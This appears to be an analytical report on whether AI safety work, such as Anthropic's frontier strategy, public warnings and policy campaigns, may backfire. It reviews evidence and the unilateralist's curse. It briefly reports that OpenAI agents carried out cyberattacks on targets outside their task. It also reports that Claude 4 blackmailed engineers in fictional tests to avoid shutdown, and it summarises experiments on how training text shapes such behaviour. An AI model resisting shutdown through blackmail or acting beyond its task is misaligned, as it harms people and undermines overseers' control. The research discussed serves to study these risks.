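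Another participant doubted that a slower start would have helped much, because the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If so, bringing AI forward in the 2010s used up time that was worth relatively little. A more crowded race does more harm in 2026, now that there are models worth studying and extra months would be valuable.

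### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the founders started Anthropic believing they could lower the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is the right comparison for judging whether a company has done accidental harm.

Amodei calls this mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic develops safety methods and publishes them for other companies to use. Its responsible practices also attract good staff, so rivals have to match them to compete for recruits. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, and rivals might have become interested for other reasons.

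He argues that a leading company has more power to get others to improve, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Another argument for leading is that if the cautious companies slow down, less cautious ones take over. Astral Codex Ten illustrated this with invented dates, as a choice between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 and from Facebook in 2044. OpenAI in 2040 is the better option only if the company's extra caution would reduce the risk by more than four more years of preparation would. The choice might look very different if the gap were thirty years.

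By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. He also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and for an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He still opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

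At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

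Those are real sacrifices for a company in a close race, and they count against the idea that Anthropic would never give up any of its lead. They don't show that its existence has lowered the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate. Such a company can also do net harm if competition from it makes all the others go faster.

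### A former employee's objection

Shaya Zarkesh thinks this may have happened. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic had made the world better off, and about three months later he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 2026).

Zarkesh believes Anthropic's founders were sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. Founders who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Along the way, it dropped a commitment to pause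 unilaterally under certain conditions.

In his view this sped up the race in three ways: Anthropic advanced the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He is more worried about the effect on cooperation. A company that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, because its justification weakens if they seem more trustworthy. Zarkesh felt this himself, and says he didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left.

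His example is OpenAI's publication of figures on how well its underlying models predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh sees this as an olive branch that could lead to a shared way of limiting the pace, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, he complained that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure only one sentence and wrote that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hope to influence.

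Zarkesh isn't the only doubter. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when another researcher resigned in September, staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. But Zarkesh doesn't estimate how many weeks or months Anthropic sped up the race by, and Chinese developers could have trained on OpenAI's outputs instead of Anthropic's. His account of the company's incentives is more persuasive, since he saw them from inside and it doesn't depend on such an estimate. It also suggests watching whether Anthropic will support a limit on AI progress that would end its lead and leave a rival better placed.

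In his essay, Amodei admits that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy. He says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zarkesh gives it credit for some of the same sacrifices but disagrees with Amodei about its overall record.

### What faster progress at Anthropic can show

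The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

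Taken at face value, the doubling makes the delay look small. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, the company would still make 92 weeks' worth.

METR also saw more reason for concern than Anthropic had expressed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This difference is consistent with Zarkesh's worry about motivated reasoning, but it could also be an honest disagreement over uncertain evidence.

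METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so we can't tell from this how fast AI would be advancing if the company had never existed. Without Anthropic, many of its researchers would probably be at OpenAI or Google, using similar AI tools to do similar work. Those companies might then be moving faster than they are now, because talent would be concentrated in fewer companies, or more slowly, because they would face less competition. To estimate Anthropic's effect, we would need evidence about its competitors, such as whether they brought releases forward or spent more because of Anthropic.

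## Judging public warnings and policy campaigns, and deciding whether to act

The effect of a public warning depends on how other people react, which the person giving it cannot control. It might persuade investors and governments that AI is worth racing to build, turn safety into one political party's cause, or lead to rules that leave a few large companies in control of AI.

The events of autumn 2026 offer a short test of all three. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with the warning that other staff endorsed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Elon Musk agreed within hours and that OpenAI's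 Sam Altman promised similar steps.

### Advertising AI's power

Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects to campaigners telling the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. A government could believe both claims and decide to build AI first. The essay also says that campaigners rarely explain why slower development would be more careful.

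Investors were keen that September. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, but those plans became public the day before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused them. Earlier warnings may have helped convince investors that AI was powerful, but the products also helped convince them.

The American government's early response was closer to what campaigners wanted. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models, and asked for a way to report incidents. The government could still race to develop AI while studying these risks.

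Chinese critics say such calls fuel confrontation. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", supported export controls on advanced chips, and wanted China to accept similar limits on the pace of development. Analysts quoted by Global Times saw this as an attempt to lock in America's advantage in the name of safety. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

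Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, not about the slowdown. That is a reason to doubt that it can be useful to ask a rival for restraint and argue for staying ahead of it in the same essay. Guo's answer doesn't show that China became less willing to accept limits, and a state-run newspaper has its own reasons to oppose export controls.

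### Turning safety into a partisan issue

The evidence of a political backlash is better. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that after Coxon's resignation, people on X accused those who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety evaluators to a partisan "censorship industry". Wang's student newspaper article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

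Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups are behind much of the backlash, and that their arguments have reached the White House. If so, some of it would have come whenever regulation looked likely, and the warnings mainly affected its timing. But Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread the warnings.

Campaign donations don't suggest that AI safety has become a losing cause. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. But that quarter ended on 30 September, so most of it came before the calls for a slowdown. Donations are also weak evidence of whether support is splitting along party lines.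 Polls of each party's voters before and after September would be more informative.

### Concentrating control

In a September article in *Reason*, *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, Matthew Petti argues that the movement defeats its own purpose. Petti says would-be regulators, including the industry's own leaders, are trying to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". In Petti's view, a ban on uncontrolled research would prevent the public from finding out what AI can do and from getting the technology it needs to defend itself against harmful uses. Petti also argues that the beliefs behind the movement have led companies to design AI in ways that make it harder to control.

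Regulation can favour large companies. If an audit costs $5 million, to use an invented figure, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. But not everything Amodei asked for would help the leading companies. Access for outside evaluators would let them see more of what companies do, and a limit on progress would bind the leaders first. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that he also wanted common safety standards, which could shut out small developers if they applied to everyone rather than only to the largest models. Petti's warning is therefore a forecast about how lawmakers would write the rules. It is worth taking seriously when drafting a bill, but it isn't evidence that the September calls had already concentrated control.

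Some critics go further and say that the companies never meant what they said. Legum saw no substantive sign in September that Anthropic was slowing down, though the company's six-week delay came later. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that such a plot would be very stupid and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Company leaders had also been worried for years. Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

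This is a strong answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't refute Petti's argument, because sincere people can also ask for rules that entrench large companies.

Opposition to a slowdown also isn't evidence that campaigning for one backfired. A campaign backfires if it causes something that is bad even if slowing AI down is good, such as a government crash programme, or a law that keeps out small developers without lowering the risk. Wang's charge is that effective altruists coordinated, which people can do for good policies as well as bad ones. Someone who wants AI to advance faster will count a successful slowdown as harm, but they are disputing the campaign's goal. The backlash does show that the warnings antagonised people, which is a real but smaller harm.

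### Do warnings make models misbehave?

Warnings and other writing about misaligned AI might backfire by helping to produce it. Language models learn from internet text, which includes a great deal about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and they may learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. Experiments can test this. Schmied thought the possibility too implausible or minor to list.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

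Each version then chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
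| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad AIs added six points on the matching scenarios and nothing on the others. They totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, and a long essay of 10,000 tokens would be about two-millionths of that. Removing the AI text made more difference, so ordinary writing about AI seems to matter. But the filter removed science fiction along with safety research, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and many of them describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, so discussing the danger isn't necessarily harmful.

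The researchers then gave all four versions the same further training as chat assistants. Afterwards, the version trained on documents about bad AIs chose the bad action less often than the ordinary version. But some of the harm lasted when the researchers added the documents only near the end of the initial training. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the team had the resources for only one run of each.

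OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The documents had the expected effect on the original questions, though a smaller one. In more realistic tests of chat and AI agents, the bad documents did no consistent harm. On the chat tests, the model trained on them did at least as well as one trained on neither set.

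Anthropic blames such text for Claude 4 sometimes blackmailing engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company as believing that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Teaching Claude Why*. They found that gaps in safety training had let the model fall back on earlier expectations about AIs, which it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about good AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that such training helps, but not that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail.

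Later training can also override what a model learned earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for choosing trading ships. After further training on examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When 2% of those examples instead favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

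None of these experiments isolated the effect of writing about AI risk. Based on what they did find, the possible effect on training data is a poor reason to avoid writing about it, especially since developers can add or remove documents themselves.

### The unilateralist's curse

Because the evidence on campaigns is so thin, informed people will disagree about most of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this is dangerous when any one person can go ahead alone. Each person's estimate of a project's value is its true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a bad project is good, and N people could each launch it, then:

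chance that somebody launches it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten people independently estimate a project's value, each with a standard error of 1, and its true value is −1. Each person has a 16% chance of judging the project beneficial, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%, even if nobody is biased or selfish.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any one of the ten can block a project, they will block 82% of projects worth +1. If blocking a project takes three objectors, they will block only about 20%. Requiring three objectors also stops nearly every project worth −1, since at least eight of the ten would have to misjudge such a project for it to go ahead.

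People who can't consult each other can still protect themselves by setting a higher bar for acting. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if their own estimate of the project's value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

All these figures assume independent errors. If the ten people have read the same essays and trust the same experts, they may all make the same mistake. If they always make the same error, the project worth −1 looks good to all ten 16% of the time, and a poll then finds no objectors. AI safety is a small field in which many people share sources and funders, so ten opinions may be only as informative as two or three independent ones. Asking only people who could run the project makes this worse, because those who thought it a bad idea may never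 have acquired the skills.

The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that history has benefited a lot from those who resisted it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether following their advice would have made history better. Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had polled colleagues with the same clearance. But Bostrom and colleagues suspect that we remember the times when acting alone succeeded better than the times when it failed. One commenter on the post suggests a sensible compromise, which is to think independently but act together with others.

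### Going through a decision

A small group could apply the advice from 80,000 Hours in order when deciding, for example, whether to run national advertisements for a law requiring companies to have a licence to train the largest AI models.

1. **Drop the options that could do great harm.** A plan with a large downside and a larger upside is worth it only if the estimates are about right, and they probably aren't. The group might rule out advertisements that attack one party. If all the best options are risky, which is common, it should look for the strongest arguments against each and prefer a plan that seems good on several views of the problem.

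2. **Ask informed people whether the project would be harmful.** Plenty of people will think that any given project is useless, and that is little reason to stop. But if a significant minority expects significant harm, 80,000 Hours says not to go ahead. People with a record of good judgement should count for more. To avoid shared errors, the group should ask a small AI developer and people from both parties as well as its friends.

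3. **Match the project to your skill.** 80,000 Hours generally suggests one to three years in a field before leading high-stakes work. A campaign to change national policy needs much more vetting than a few student events. If nobody in the group has worked on legislation, it could do research for an organisation that has.

4. **Avoid what you can't reverse.** A campaign that introduces many people to an issue creates first impressions that are hard to change, and rapid hiring is hard to undo. The group could begin in one city. A trial would show whether viewers like the law, but as with Scared Straight, better attitudes don't guarantee a better outcome.

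The first step rules out too much if people treat doing nothing as the safe choice. Almost any public campaign could backfire badly, but silence could also be disastrous if the danger from AI is real, so the group has to compare the two risks. In the second step, even the fairly lenient rule of three would block a fifth of the good projects in the example above, and giving each adviser a veto would block most of them.

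Someone who waits three years may also miss the important decisions, since governments may make them sooner. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for emergencies such as Covid-19, when there was no time to train everyone who could help. If AI became similarly urgent, a newcomer could work under someone experienced. People who already have the skill and contacts have less excuse to hold back, since they are best placed to take on risky projects.

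### How sure anyone can be of the sign

Following every step still won't show that a project does more good than harm. In a remark quoted by Schmied, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says he thinks the odds are "worse than 51/49". This is separate from his estimate in the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, where he gives roughly even odds that AI will go well even if people remain reckless.

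If an action has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, the expected gain is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 of that amount, which could still be worth having when the stakes are enormous. But nobody can estimate the effects of safety work to within 5%, and if the harm would be just 5% larger than the good, the result is a slight loss, 0.51 − (0.49 × 1.05) = −0.0045.

Some philosophers would say that even 51/49 is too precise. The argument from unawareness is that most of what matters about our actions may depend on possibilities nobody has thought of, particularly in the far future. We can't assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because we have no evidence that they are equally likely and equally large. Perhaps the most anyone can defend is a range. If a project's value could be anywhere from −5 to +6, and careful planning moves the range to −4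 to +7, the planning has helped, but we still can't call the project better or worse than doing nothing.

One reply is that the argument applies equally to doing nothing. Leaving AI safety to others also has effects nobody has imagined, so ignorance is no reason to prefer it. People can still choose based on the effects they understand. Someone who finds a way to stop AI agents from attacking hospitals has a good reason to publish it, even without knowing its effects over the next thousand years. This reply justifies acting, but it leaves open whether the total effect will be positive.
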